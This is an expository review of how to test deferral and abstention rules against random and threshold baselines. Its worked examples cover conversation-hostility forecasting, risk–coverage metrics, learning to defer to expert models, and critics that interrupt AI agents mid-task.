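An analysis of the real replies gives some independent support. Kim and colleagues used a slightly looser version of the rule, which defers more often, and compared the phrases typical of replies after a deferral with those typical of replies after an alert that the rule let through. Replies after an alert contained more accusations ("people like you", "the fact that you"). Replies after a deferral contained more hedged disagreement ("would argue that") and more discussion of what a word means. This is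 the hoped-for difference, although a reply can be polite in a conversation that later turns hostile.

### A higher threshold does most of the work

Raising the alert threshold is a much simpler way to reduce false alarms than simulating replies. Comparing the rule with a raised threshold is a harder test than comparing it with random deferral, because the base model's estimates already carry information about which alerts are weak. Kim and colleagues searched for the threshold at which the base system would have the same FPR as their rule. They searched on the test data to make this baseline as strong as possible, though a team could not do so in practice.

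At the shared FPR of 26.7 per cent, the higher threshold has a recall of 66.8 per cent and the deferral rule has a recall of 68.4 per cent. The difference of 1.6 points is about 31 of the 1,960 hostile conversations.

Kim and colleagues repeated the comparison for all nine settings of the rule, which range from deferring when at least two of the ten simulated replies are calm to deferring only when all ten are. The table shows five of these settings.

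| Calm replies needed to defer | FPR, rule | Recall, rule | FPR, threshold | Recall, threshold | Accuracy, rule | Accuracy, threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 16.8 | 51.3 | 16.6 | 49.8 | 67.2 | 66.5 |
| 4 | 20.4 | 58.5 | 20.2 | 56.2 | 69.0 | 68.0 |
| 6 | 23.3 | 63.2 | 22.9 | 60.7 | 70.0 | 68.9 |
| 8 | 26.7 | 68.4 | 26.7 | 66.8 | 70.9 | 70.0 |
| 10 | 31.5 | 73.9 | 31.3 | 72.5 | 71.2 | 70.6 |

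The rule is more accurate at all nine settings, by 0.6 to 1.1 points. This consistency is encouraging, but the settings share the same conversations and simulated replies, so they are far from independent confirmations. The setting that looks best on the test data requires ten calm replies. It gives higher accuracy, 71.2 per cent, than the setting Kim and colleagues chose for their main results, with a smaller fall in the FPR.

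These figures also show how much of the rule's selectivity comes from the simulations. If we interpolate between the published thresholds, a base system with an alert rate of 47.6 per cent would have an FPR of about 27.4 per cent and a recall of about 67.7 per cent. That is roughly 2.1 points better than random cancellation on each measure, while the rule is 2.8 points better. So the base model's own estimates could have provided about three quarters of the rule's gain over random cancellation. The simulated replies add around 0.7 points, but they require generating and scoring ten replies at every tense moment.

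### The Wikipedia conversations

Kim and colleagues ran the same systems on a smaller set of 4,188 conversations between Wikipedia editors, again half of them hostile. The printed results appear to contain an error. The last column below gives the accuracy calculated from the printed FPR and recall, using the formula for balanced classes.

| | FPR | Recall | Accuracy, printed | Accuracy, recalculated |
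|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base system | 36.7 | 75.4 | 69.4 | 69.4 |
| Selective deferral | 35.3 | 71.6 | 69.2 | 68.2 |
| Random deferral | 33.6 | 72.7 | 68.0 | 69.6 |
| Threshold tuned to the same FPR | 33.5 | 72.6 | 69.5 | 69.6 |

The FPR values printed for selective and random deferral may have been swapped. As printed, random deferral beats the learned rule on both FPR and recall, but these are the only two rows where the recalculated accuracy disagrees with the printed one, by more than a point in each. Swapping the two FPR values changes the recalculated accuracies to 69.0 for selective deferral and 68.7 for random deferral, much closer to the printed figures. The tuned threshold also suggests a swap. It was meant to match the FPR of selective deferral, and its FPR is 33.5, which is close to the 33.6 printed for random deferral rather than the 35.3 printed for selective deferral.

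A swap is therefore the most likely explanation, although the row for random deferral is still off by 0.7 points after the correction and may contain a second error. The table does not support the claim that random deferral did better on Wikipedia. With the values exchanged, selective deferral would have the lower FPR and the higher accuracy. Its gain over cancelling base alerts at random, at the same alert rate, would be about 0.8 points on each measure, well below the 2.8 points on ChangeMyView.

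The comparison with the threshold does not depend on the correction. A higher threshold gives a recall of 72.6 per cent, while the rule gives 71.6 per cent with no better an FPR. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that threshold tuning does better here, and point out that the Wikipedia set excludes conversations with any attack or toxic language before the final comment, which leaves few quarrels for people to recover from. Tran and colleagues' counts are consistent with this. On Wikipedia, about 22 per cent of Gemma2's false alerts had faded by the last comment, compared with half on ChangeMyView.

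The threshold's lead in recall amounts to about four of the 419 hostile conversations in the Wikipedia test set, which is too few to prove that it is the better method. However, it also takes less computation, and a forum whose discussions rarely grow tense and then calm down would have little reason to simulate replies.

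## Random baselines in selective classification and routing

Kim and colleagues had to program and run their random control, but this is often unnecessary for a classifier that abstains or a system that passes hard cases to another model, because the average result of random deferral is a straight line on the usual plots. Some papers print this line and label it "random", while others leave the reader to add it.

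### The flat line at the base error rate

Many abstaining classifiers give each answer a confidence score and withhold the answers that score below a threshold. A risk–coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as the threshold varies. At full coverage, selective risk equals the overall error rate, *r*<sub>0</sub>. If the scores are informative, the curve falls as coverage shrinks, because the remaining answers are more often right. Random rejection leaves selective risk unchanged on average, so its expected curve is a flat line at *r*<sub>0</sub>.

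The area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC) is the average selective risk over all coverages, and lower is better. For random rejection it equals *r*<sub>0</sub>, the risk at full coverage. Franc and colleagues point out that AURC is the expected selective risk when the target coverage is chosen uniformly at random.

In the earlier example of ten cheques, the machine misreads cheques 1, 2, 3 and 6, so *r*<sub>0</sub> is 0.4. The bank rejects the most doubtful cheques first, starting with cheque 1. The table gives the selective risk at each step.

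| Cheques accepted | 10 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 | 4 or fewer | AURC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine's ranking | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.149 |
| Perfect ranking | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.113 |
| Random (average) | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |

Even a perfect ranking has an AURC above zero, because a bank that rejects only two cheques can't avoid all four errors. AURC therefore depends on how accurate the machine is as well as on how well it ranks its answers. To isolate the ranking, researchers can place AURC on a scale between the perfect and the random result:

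normalised AURC = (AURC − perfect AURC) ÷ (random AURC − perfect AURC)

A perfect ranking scores 0, random rejection scores 1, and anything above 1 is worse than random. The machine's ranking scores about 0.13.

### Uncertainty scores that barely beat chance

*When should we trust the annotation?* (Jürgens, De Waele and colleagues, 2026) uses this normalised score to compare ways of rejecting doubtful molecular identifications. A tandem mass spectrometer breaks up a molecule and records the masses of the fragments. A neural network then predicts a fingerprint of 4,096 structural features, each present or absent, and ranks up to 256 candidate molecules by how well they match it.

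On a test set of 17,556 spectra, the best version of their main model, an ensemble of five networks, ranks the right molecule first only 13.1 per cent of the time. Random rejection therefore has an AURC of 0.869, and even a perfect ranking would have an AURC of about 0.60. The best rejection score has an AURC of roughly 0.69, which would look terrible without these two reference points but is about two thirds of the way from random to perfect (0.347 on the normalised scale).

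| Basis for rejecting a spectrum | Normalised AURC, right molecule ranked first | Normalised AURC, right molecule in top 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Total uncertainty about the candidates | 0.347 | 0.359 |
| Confidence in the top candidate | 0.366 | 0.498 |
| Number of candidates | 0.548 | 0.390 |
| Total uncertainty about the fingerprint | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Distance from the nearest training examples | 0.985 | 0.929 |

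When the goal is to find the right molecule, rejecting the spectra least like the training data is hardly better than rejecting at random, and using uncertainty about the fingerprint is only slightly better. Jürgens and colleagues explain that a confident fingerprint prediction can still lead to the wrong molecule if several candidates have similar structures, while an uncertain one may be enough if the right candidate is structurally distinct. The same uncertainty is informative when the goal is to predict the fingerprint itself accurately, so whether a score beats random rejection depends on what counts as an error.

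The result for the number of candidates is the strongest evidence against treating random rejection as a sufficient test. This number comes from a database search and requires no estimate of uncertainty. Yet when success means having the right molecule in the top 20, rejecting the spectra with the most candidates works better than using the network's confidence. This is partly trivial, because the right molecule is always among the candidates and so must be in the top 20 when there are 20 or fewer.

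### Confident errors and a second area

Traub and colleagues object that AURC gives far too much weight to errors made with high confidence. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, derive the weight exactly. If *G* is the share of cases with confidence no higher than the case in question, an error on that case has weight

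−ln(1 − *G*)

An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69, one at the 90th percentile 2.3, and one at the 99th percentile 4.6. The weights average 1 over all cases. If confidence is unrelated to correctness, the errors also have an average weight of 1, which is another way to see why random rejection scores *r*<sub>0</sub>.

Traub and colleagues found a real example in CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, where the system with the better AURC was less accurate and worse at ranking its errors than the system it was compared with. The other system made 446 errors, but four confident ones produced the first four peaks in its selective risk. The photographs behind the most confident errors were highly ambiguous or had wrong labels, so AURC may also magnify mistakes in the test data.

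Their alternative, the area under the generalized risk–coverage curve (AUGRC), replaces selective risk with generalized risk, the number of accepted errors divided by the number of all cases. Under random rejection, generalized risk falls in a straight line from *r*<sub>0</sub>, the error rate at full coverage, to zero when the system answers nothing, so the area is *r*<sub>0</sub>/2. An error at confidence percentile *G* has weight *G*, so the most confident error counts about twice as much as one at the median, rather than many times as much.

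AUGRC also has a simple formula. Let AUROC be the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Then

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × *r*<sub>0</sub> × (1 − *r*<sub>0</sub>) + *r*<sub>0</sub>²/2

With random scores, AUROC is one half and the AUGRC formula reduces to *r*<sub>0</sub>/2. For the ten cheques, AUGRC is 0.10, compared with 0.20 for random rejection and 0.08 for a perfect ranking.

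AUGRC fits the definition of selectivity better than AURC does. If an accepted error has a loss of 1 and a rejection has a loss of 0, the vertical gap between the random line and the generalized risk curve at any coverage equals the rule's selectivity. The average selectivity over all coverages is therefore *r*<sub>0</sub>/2 − AUGRC. On the ordinary risk–coverage plot, the gap is selectivity divided by coverage. At 1 per cent coverage, the gap is 100 times the selectivity, so a few confident errors can dominate AURC.

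A ranking can beat chance by one area but not by the other. Suppose the machine misreads only cheques 1, 2 and 10. Two of its three errors are at the doubtful end of the ranking, where they belong, but the third is on the cheque it is most sure of.

| | Machine's ranking | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| AURC | 0.324 | 0.300 |
| AUGRC | 0.115 | 0.150 |

The ranking is worse than random by AURC but clearly better by AUGRC, and both calculations are correct. A bank that accepts only the one or two cheques ranked safest would do better to pick them at random, but a bank that rejects only the two or three ranked most doubtful would do much worse by picking at random.

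Traub and colleagues compared 13 confidence scores on six real data sets, and the three best scores changed on five of the six when they replaced AURC with AUGRC. They resampled each test set 500 times and found the rankings stable under both measures, so the changes are unlikely to be noise.

AURC is still used. Zhou and colleagues cite the objection but don't answer it. They focus on how accurately a small sample can estimate AURC and how to train a network to reduce it. Jürgens and colleagues also report AURC, in its normalised form. The objection seems right when comparing methods in general, but someone who plans to accept only a small fraction of answers has good reason to worry about confident errors. Traub and colleagues themselves suggest a partial AUGRC for applications where some coverages are irrelevant.

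### The straight line between two models

When a system passes cases to an expert, which may be a person or another model, the usual plot shows overall accuracy against the deferral rate *d*. It starts at the base model's accuracy and ends at the expert's. Random routing gives

accuracy = (1 − *d*) × base accuracy + *d* × expert accuracy

which is a straight line between the two ends. Imai and Li's line for random treatment is the same, with the expert in place of the treatment.

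Soen, Thobaben and colleagues (2026) calculate this line for each experiment in *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer*. Their method leaves both models unchanged and trains a small network to decide which cases to defer. The method weights the training data once towards cases the base model handles well and once towards cases the expert handles well. The network learns to estimate the ratio between the two weightings, and the system defers where the ratio favours the expert. The network's only input is the base model's output probabilities, so the system can decide whether to defer without consulting the expert.

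One set of experiments involved classifying photographs from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled images. The base model had an accuracy of 67.57 per cent. One expert, a better network trained on the full data, reached 70.79 per cent. Another expert had the same design but was trained on all the dog photographs and only 4 per cent of the rest, and its accuracy was 43.07 per cent. The table shows the accuracy of the whole system at three deferral rates.

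| Expert and rule | 25% deferred | 50% deferred | 75% deferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Good expert** | | | |
| Random | 68.38 | 69.18 | 69.99 |
| Base model's confidence | 70.01 | 70.92 | 70.84 |
| Density ratio | 70.17 | 70.96 | 70.86 |
| **Dog specialist** | | | |
| Random | 61.45 | 55.32 | 49.20 |
| Base model's confidence | 63.69 | 56.87 | 48.28 |
| Earlier two-stage method | 62.08 | 54.44 | 47.42 |
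| Density ratio | 66.46 | 61.61 | 54.26 |

With the good expert, using the density ratio to choose which quarter of the photographs to defer raises accuracy by 2.60 points. Deferring a random quarter would raise it by 0.81 points, so about two thirds of the gain comes from selection. At a deferral rate of 90 per cent, the method raises accuracy by 3.25 points and random deferral would raise it by 2.90, so selection adds only 0.35 points.

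At 50 per cent deferral, the combined system is slightly more accurate than the expert alone. Random routing could not achieve this on average, because its expected accuracy never exceeds that of the better component. A system that clearly beats both of its components must therefore be selecting cases, and showing this does not require a random control.

The dog specialist is a harsher test. At 50 per cent deferral, the two-stage method does worse than random routing. Soen and colleagues' density-ratio rule beats random routing by 6.3 points, but every system in that half of the table is less accurate than the base model alone. The rule chooses well which cases to defer, but deferring a quarter or more of them is a mistake in this setting.

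Deferring on low confidence does better than random routing at deferral rates of 25 and 50 per cent, but worse at 75 per cent. Low confidence indicates that the base model may be wrong, but not that the expert would be right, and this expert is usually worse than the base model on anything but dogs.

A rule could do well here just by sending photographs of dogs to the dog specialist. Soen and colleagues therefore also scored the systems on the photographs without dogs, where the base model is right 67.1 per cent of the time and the expert 38.3 per cent. At 50 per cent deferral, the density-ratio rule is right on 57.7 per cent of these photographs, compared with 52.7 per cent for random routing, so it must also be picking out photographs without dogs on which deferring to the expert reduces accuracy relatively little.

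A weak expert can still be useful if the rule is selective enough and defers little. In a test on images of skin lesions, the base model's accuracy was about 76.0 per cent and the expert's about 72.4. With 20 per cent of the images deferred, random routing would have lowered accuracy to 75.2 per cent. The two-stage method lowered it to 74.4, while a version of the density-ratio rule raised it to 76.5. That is only half a point better than never deferring, but random routing would have lost 0.7 points.

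A method with a theoretical guarantee still needs to be compared with random deferral. Soen and colleagues prove that one version of their method approaches the best possible rule for a given penalty for deferring, if the small network learns its task well enough. With the good expert and one of the settings that the proof covers, this version reached 68.49 per cent at a deferral rate of 50 per cent, while random routing reached 69.18 per cent. The proof holds at one particular threshold, but the experiment varied the threshold to reach each deferral rate.

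Comparing two routers at the same deferral rate also equalises their cost if every call to the expert costs the same. When calls to a larger language model are priced by length, a router that sends it mostly long questions will spend more than a random router with the same deferral rate. It is then fairer to plot spending on the horizontal axis, so that the routers can be compared at equal spending. The random line still runs between the two models.

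### Several experts

With more than one expert, a random control has to match each expert's share of the cases as well as the total share deferred. *Theory and Algorithms for Learning with Multi-Class Abstention and Multi-Expert Deferral*, a doctoral thesis (Mao, 2025), includes such a control. On the Housing data set, the base model's mean squared error is 22.72. With one expert, the learned rule defers 91 per cent of the cases. With three experts, it sends 4, 35 and 60 per cent to the first, second and third, and keeps about 1 per cent.

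| Experts available | Learned rule | Random, as published | Random, calculated | Best expert alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.26 | 17.77 | 17.85 | 17.37 |
| 2 | 14.82 | 15.43 | 15.79 | 15.07 |
| 3 | 12.02 | 12.92 | 13.83 | 12.72 |

Most of the improvement over the base model comes from using better predictors. With three experts, the learned rule lowers the error by 10.70, and the published random control lowers it by 9.80. The learned rule defers almost everything, so it can't gain much from deciding whether to defer, and its advantage over the random control must come mainly from choosing between experts.

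The fourth column is the average error of the base model and the experts, weighted by their shares of the cases. For three experts, it is 0.9 higher than the published control, which is more than rounding in the shares can explain. Mao's random draw may have been lucky, or the shares may have varied between runs. Using the calculated figure as the control would double the gain from selection, from 0.9 to 1.8.

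The evidence is weak. The standard deviation between runs is 1.97 for the learned rule with three experts and 2.45 for the random control, and the thesis doesn't report run-by-run differences. The learned rule also beats a simpler policy, sending every case to the third expert, by only 0.7.

A control that matched only the total number of deferrals would have greatly overstated the gain from selection here. If it had deferred 99 per cent of the cases and divided them equally among the three experts, its error would have been about 15.1, and the learned rule would have appeared to gain 3.1 from selection. Much of that gain would have come from using the best expert most often, which requires no knowledge of the individual case.

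### A whole curve or a single point

A team that publishes the full curve usually doesn't need to run a random control. The ends of the curve determine the random line, and a calculated line, unlike Mao's control, has no noise from the random draw. The team still needs a confidence interval for the gap between the curve and that line at the deferral rate it plans to use. For example, a hospital that will always refer 10 per cent of its scans needs to know the gap at 10 per cent, which a good average over all rates doesn't establish.

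Many rules have only one operating point, perhaps because they give a yes or no instead of a score. For a classifier that abstains, the random baseline is still easy to find, because random abstention has an expected selective risk of *r*<sub>0</sub>, the risk when every case is answered, at any coverage. Some methods choose a threshold that guarantees a maximum selective risk. Jürgens and colleagues use a method that allows a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding this limit. If the limit is below *r*<sub>0</sub> and the system still answers some cases, the guarantee is evidence that the rule selects cases better than chance, because random rejection can't bring the expected risk below *r*<sub>0</sub>.

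To compute a random baseline for routing, a team also needs to know how accurate the specialist would be on all cases, not only the deferred ones. Suppose a system defers 30 per cent of its cases to a specialist and its accuracy rises from 84 to 88 per cent. If the specialist would be right on 94 per cent of all cases, random routing would reach 87 per cent, so the rule's selection adds one point. If the specialist would be right on 99 per cent, random routing would reach 88.5 per cent, so the rule selects worse than chance. The team can estimate the specialist's overall accuracy by having the specialist also judge a random sample of the cases the system kept.

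The straight line also fails when deferral affects later decisions, as in the conversation forecaster or a program that stops an AI agent mid-task. The team then has to run the random control.

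## A second case: critics that interrupt AI agents

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task in steps, for example by searching, reading a page and then answering. A critic is a second model that scores those steps and interrupts the agent when it predicts failure. Interruption is a kind of deferral because it holds back the agent's next action, and it can happen at any step. In *The Intervention Paradox*, published in February 2026, Vasudev and colleagues compared a critic's interruptions with interruptions made at the same rate without the critic, and found that the critic did only slightly better.

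### The critic and its two interruptions

The critic is a small language model with 0.6 billion parameters, trained on about 4,000 examples. Its AUROC is 0.94, which means it gives a failing example a higher risk than a succeeding one 94 per cent of the time. Its AUROC is 0.98 on examples from Qwen-3-8B, one of the three agents in the study.

When the predicted risk passes a threshold, usually 0.6, the system interrupts the agent. It either rolls back the latest step and lets the agent try again, or keeps the step and adds a warning that the action may lead to failure and the agent should reconsider.

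The effect depends heavily on the agent. On HotPotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several sources, rollbacks cut the success rate of MiniMax-M2.1 from 64 to 38 per cent. GLM-4.7 stayed at 70.3 per cent, although the critic interrupted it nearly as often (2.5 times per task, compared with 2.8 for MiniMax-M2.1). In one run, an agent had the right answer to a question about the cast of *Scream 2* at its first step. The critic interrupted, the agent began a search, the critic interrupted the search, and the agent ran out of steps after 18 without answering.

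### Recoveries and disruptions

Vasudev and colleagues summarise these effects in a formula. Let *p* be the share of tasks that the agent fails when left alone, *r* the share of those failures that interruption turns into successes, and *d* the share of successes that it turns into failures. Then

change in success rate = *p* × *r* − (1 − *p*) × *d*

In one run of 100 HotPotQA questions, Qwen-3-8B failed 42 without interruptions. With interruptions, it recovered 7 of these but lost 11 of the 58 it would otherwise have answered correctly. So *r* is 17 per cent, *d* is 19 per cent, and success falls by 4 percentage points. Interruption has no net effect on success when *p* equals *d* ÷ (*r* + *d*), here 53 per cent. An agent with the same *r* and *d* that fails less often than this does better without the critic.

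They recommend estimating *r* and *d* in a pilot of 50 to 100 tasks before deployment. A pilot of 50 tasks would reveal a collapse like MiniMax's, but it could not reliably detect a loss of 4 points because the standard error would be about 6 points.

The formula measures a critic's total effect, not how well it chooses which steps to interrupt. Both *r* and *d* depend on those choices, so a loss could come from poor choices or from interruptions that do harm at any step. To separate these causes, Vasudev and colleagues compared several policies on HotPotQA, all using rollbacks with Qwen-3-8B.

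| Policy | Success rate |
|---|---|
| No interruptions | 57.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.7 | 54.0% |
| Interrupt only after step 5 | 53.0% |
| Critic, threshold 0.6 | 51.0% |
| Matched to the critic's rate | 49.0% |
| Random 20% of steps | 48.3% |
| Random 50% of steps | 41.7% |

Interrupting at random, as often as the critic does, lowers the agent's score by 8 points, while the critic's own interruptions lower it by 6. Vasudev and colleagues conclude that most of the harm comes from interrupting at all, not from bad timing. On these figures, the critic's choice of steps is 2 points better than a random choice, but the agent would still do better with no critic.

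### How much the two points can bear

A gap of 2 points is too small to establish selectivity. The HotPotQA experiments used 100 tasks and three random seeds, and Vasudev and colleagues estimated that they could reliably detect only effects of about 5 points or more. If each policy's 300 runs were independent, the gap would have a standard error of about 4 points, though using the same tasks for every policy should reduce that somewhat.

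The paper's other results also suggest a good deal of noise. In the main experiments, the same critic with the same threshold and rollbacks scored 54.7 per cent instead of 51.0, which would put it 5.7 points above the matched policy. Success was 51 per cent at a threshold of 0.4, 43 at 0.5, 54 at 0.7 and 48 at 0.9. The highest threshold should interrupt least and come closest to the uninterrupted 57 per cent, but it did worse than most of the others. The experiment therefore gives little evidence that the critic is good at picking when to interrupt, though it doesn't rule out that the critic is usefully selective.

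It is also unclear whether the matched policy intervenes at random. Vasudev and colleagues describe it as a fixed-rate policy "matched to the LLM critic's intervention frequency". This could mean a random draw at each step or a regular schedule, such as every fifth step, which might interrupt early steps more or less often than random draws would.

Matching the rate per step does not guarantee the same number of interruptions, because interruptions change how long a run lasts. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) gives an example from a system that hands control to a large language model when a faster agent gets stuck in a loop. At first, the random control called the model with a probability equal to the share of steps on which the system had called it. The control made 78 calls on one benchmark and 640 on another, while the later rescaling implies that the system had made about 131 and 420. After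 two rounds of rescaling, the control made 154 and 421 calls, so only the second match was close.

### A stricter threshold interrupts less

At a threshold of 0.7, the critic scores 54.0 per cent, 5 points more than the blind control, but the gain may come from interrupting less often rather than from choosing better. The control was matched to the critic's interruption rate at 0.6, and a stricter threshold means fewer interruptions. If the harm from blind interruption is proportional to its rate, a blind policy that interrupts three eighths as often as the control would lose only 3 points and also reach 54.0 per cent. The rate at which a blind policy would match the critic is probably lower still, since blindly interrupting 20 per cent of steps lowers the score by 8.7 points and interrupting another 30 per cent lowers it by only 6.6 more. Testing whether the stricter critic selects better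 requires a control matched to its own interruption rate.

A team can avoid this problem by fixing the number of interruptions before comparing policies. *A Score Is Not a Policy* (2026), which studies when a controller should revise its plan, sets the threshold on separate data using only the intervention count, then compares policies at that count.

The rule that interrupts only after step 5 needs the same caution, because it never interrupts short runs. Vasudev and colleagues traced every disruption they observed on HotPotQA to tasks that the agent would have solved in its first two steps. The rule can't affect those tasks, yet it scored 4 points lower than running the agent without interruption, so either some disruptions happen later or the difference is noise.

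The critic's best result came from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks in a text-based world, where its warnings raised Qwen-3-8B's success rate from 5.8 to 8.6 per cent (*p* = 0.014). Random warnings might also have helped, because the model had so few successes for them to disrupt. An adjusted version of the critic that interrupted less often reached only 7.8 per cent, as one would expect if the number of warnings mattered more than their timing. The rate-matched comparison covers only HotPotQA, so the ALFWorld gain can't be attributed to the critic's choice of when to warn.

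### Likely to fail, unlikely to be rescued

The critic picks steps poorly despite an AUROC of 0.98 on this agent's examples. The threshold may be partly responsible, since AUROC measures only how well the critic ranks examples. In the run of 100 questions described above, 78 tasks received three or more interruptions, although the agent would have failed only 42. The critic must therefore have interrupted at least 36 of the 58 tasks that were going to succeed.

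A predictor's AUROC can also be high because some tasks are harder than others. Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, give the example of two programming tasks that an agent attempted ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that scores every attempt by its task's failure rate has an AUROC of 0.90 over the 20 attempts, but 0.50 within each task, where all attempts get the same score. Over 80,036 coding runs, a similar predictor that used nothing from the current run reached 0.945. Monitors that used the run's early steps reached only 0.50 to 0.55 within a task. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues list Vasudev's critic among the predictors tested on pooled tasks, but did not measure its AUROC within tasks.

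Knowing which tasks are hard still has some value, because a critic that interrupts only on hard tasks spoils few successes. But the hardest tasks may also be the ones that no interruption can rescue. Suppose an agent fails task A 95 per cent of the time and task B 50 per cent. Interruption rescues 2 per cent of the failures on A and 40 per cent on B, and spoils 10 per cent of the successes on both. By the formula, interrupting gains 1.4 points on A and 15 points on B. Even a perfect predictor of failure would interrupt A more often than B, although interrupting A gains less.

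In terms of selectivity, a failure that interruption can't prevent has a benefit δ of zero, just like a success that survives the interruption.

*Branch-and-Commit for Frozen RL Agents* (2026) reports a rule that lowered an agent's score in a game. The rule called for extra computation whenever the agent's predicted future score was low, which was common early in the game, when the choice of action made little difference. It made 8.2 calls per episode, and the average score fell by 8.6 per cent compared with making no calls. A rule based on how widely the predicted values varied made 3.1 calls and raised the score by 7.5 per cent. The call counts differ too much for a matched comparison, but that difference can't explain why the first rule did worse than making no calls. Calling when the action matters little would explain wasted computation but not a lower score, so some of the calls must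 have done harm.

Agents also correct many errors without help. In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) found that agents using websites and desktop programs resolved 725 of 1,403 errors on their own. On the desktop tasks, the median recovery took two steps. A critic that detected every error and interrupted each time would therefore interrupt 725 times when the agent was about to recover.

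### Training on the benefit

A rule can instead learn to predict the benefit of acting. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) split an agent's run into two branches and refreshed the agent's view of the environment in only one. The two outcomes gave them δ for each case, which they used to train a rule that compares the chances of success with and without a refresh. They tested the rule on 300 ALFWorld episodes against a detector of faulty observations, having matched the two intervention rates on the training data.

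| | Benefit rule | Error detector |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes refreshed | 16.3% | 15.7% |
| Failures rescued | 11 | 6 |
| Successes spoiled | 2 | 0 |
| Gain in success rate | 3.0 points | 2.0 points |

The benefit rule leads by 1.0 point, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.67 to 2.67. Predicting benefit is the better aim in principle, but this test is too small to show that it produces better choices.

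Most interventions change nothing, so results often rest on small numbers. *Measuring the Task Value of Precision Upgrades in Closed-Loop Agents* (2026) tests when to replace a compressed model's action with one from a more precise version. Among 1,020 states, the replacement would rescue the outcome in 38 and damage it in 31. A rule that picked about a fifth of the states found 16 of the rescues, roughly twice as many as random selection would find on average, but its net gain (rescues minus damages) was not clearly better than chance. At a selection rate of 5 per cent, the net gain had a *p*-value of 0.035, or 0.10 after correction for testing three rates.

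It is not always possible to run an agent both with and without an intervention, but randomising the intervention can show where it helps on average. In *Knowing When to Intervene*, Sawarni, Xing and colleagues (2026) flipped a fair coin each time an agent proposed a tool call to decide whether a stronger model would review it. On a simulated phone, reviewing GPT-5 nano's calls to tools for time and calculations raised its score by an estimated 1.8 points (interval −0.2 to 3.8). For one of those tools, which builds timestamps, the estimated gain was 6.9 points (1.2 to 12.6). Because the team estimated effects for 49 overlapping groups of calls, a few intervals could exclude zero by chance. They suggest confirming promising targets in separate trials.

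### Random calls on engine data

Random timing does far worse in a July 2026 study of engine monitoring. *Uncertainty-Aware Sequential Decision Rules for Event-Triggered LLM Invocation in Streaming Systems* (Wang, 2026) uses simulated sensor readings from aircraft engines as they wear out. A small model processes every reading, and a rule determines when to call a large language model for a diagnosis. Random and periodic calls on 5 per cent of the steps detected almost none of the critical events. The best rule, which adjusts its threshold from feedback, missed 3.2 per cent of them.

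Wang describes the budgets as similar, but the best rule made calls on 8.9 per cent of the steps, nearly twice as many as the random baseline. The mismatch hardly affects the conclusion. If each critical event lasts one step, random calls on 8.9 per cent of the steps would catch about 8.9 per cent of the events, while the rule caught 96.8 per cent. A simple threshold on the anomaly score, a measure of how far the readings depart from normal, is closer to the random baseline's budget. It missed fewer than 5 per cent of the events while making calls on 6.2 per cent of the steps. This result is less impressive if the critical events were labelled using the same departures from normal, because such labels would automatically favour the anomaly score.

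A call also can't damage the engine in this test, because the readings are already recorded. A needless call wastes money but never turns a success into a failure, whereas a needless interruption can make an agent abandon a correct answer.

The same arithmetic gives a chance baseline for the study's weaker rules. Wang tuned the threshold of a trigger based on the small model's internal state to minimise the total penalty. When the penalty for a call was small, the trigger called on 20.0 per cent of steps and missed 80.1 per cent of critical events at the best threshold, about what random calls at that rate would miss. When the penalty for a call was half that for a miss, the best threshold was higher, and the trigger called on 19.5 per cent of steps and missed 84.1 per cent of critical events, slightly more than random calls would miss.

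## Stronger controls than random deferral

A rule will beat random deferral on average if its score is even slightly useful for predicting errors. Doku (2026), in *The Confidence Gate Theorem*, tested a system that predicts how many stars a user will give a film. For users with no history, the only measure of confidence was the number of ratings the film already had, and its rank correlation with accuracy was only 0.061. Yet withholding the quarter of predictions with the lowest counts cut the typical error from 1.057 to 1.012 stars, while withholding a random quarter would have left it about the same. In a similar test on films with no history, the correlation was 0.015 and the error still fell slightly, from 1.068 to 1.062.

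With enough test cases, even effects this small become statistically significant. A tiny p-value against random deferral is therefore evidence that a rule selects better than chance, but not that it selects well. A weak score can also stop working when conditions change. When Doku trained the system on early ratings and tested it on later ones, withholding the quarter with the lowest counts raised the error from 1.027 to 1.035, while withholding a random quarter raised it only to 1.028.

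### Four controls

A team that has beaten random deferral can go on to three harder comparisons. Each removes a different explanation for the rule's apparent success.

| Control | What it keeps equal | Explanation it removes |
|---|---|---|
| Random deferral | Deferral rate | The system makes fewer decisions |
| Base system with a higher alert threshold | FPR or alert rate | The system is just more cautious |
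| Withholding the least confident answers | Coverage | An existing confidence score would do as well |
| Both rules applied to the same base answers | The answers | The classifier improved, not the deferral |

Controls lower in the table are usually harder to beat, but a threshold on a poor confidence score can be as weak as random deferral. The last row is a condition that a team can add to any of the other comparisons.

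### Raising the alert threshold

If an alarm scores its cases, the team can already hold back the lowest-scoring alerts by raising the threshold. Suppose that in the screening example, 70 of the 78 lowest-scoring alerts are false and 8 are true.

| 78 alerts cancelled by | False | True | FPR | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw (average) | 54 | 24 | 14.0% | 56% |
| Learned rule | 66 | 12 | 12.7% | 68% |
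| Higher threshold | 70 | 8 | 12.2% | 72% |

The team should discard the learned rule, even though it easily beats random deferral, because changing one number in the base system works better.

A team often cannot match the two systems exactly. Kim and colleagues note that they could match the FPR only approximately, because the model's estimates are unevenly distributed. When several cases tie at the cut-off, the team can choose among them at random until the counts agree.

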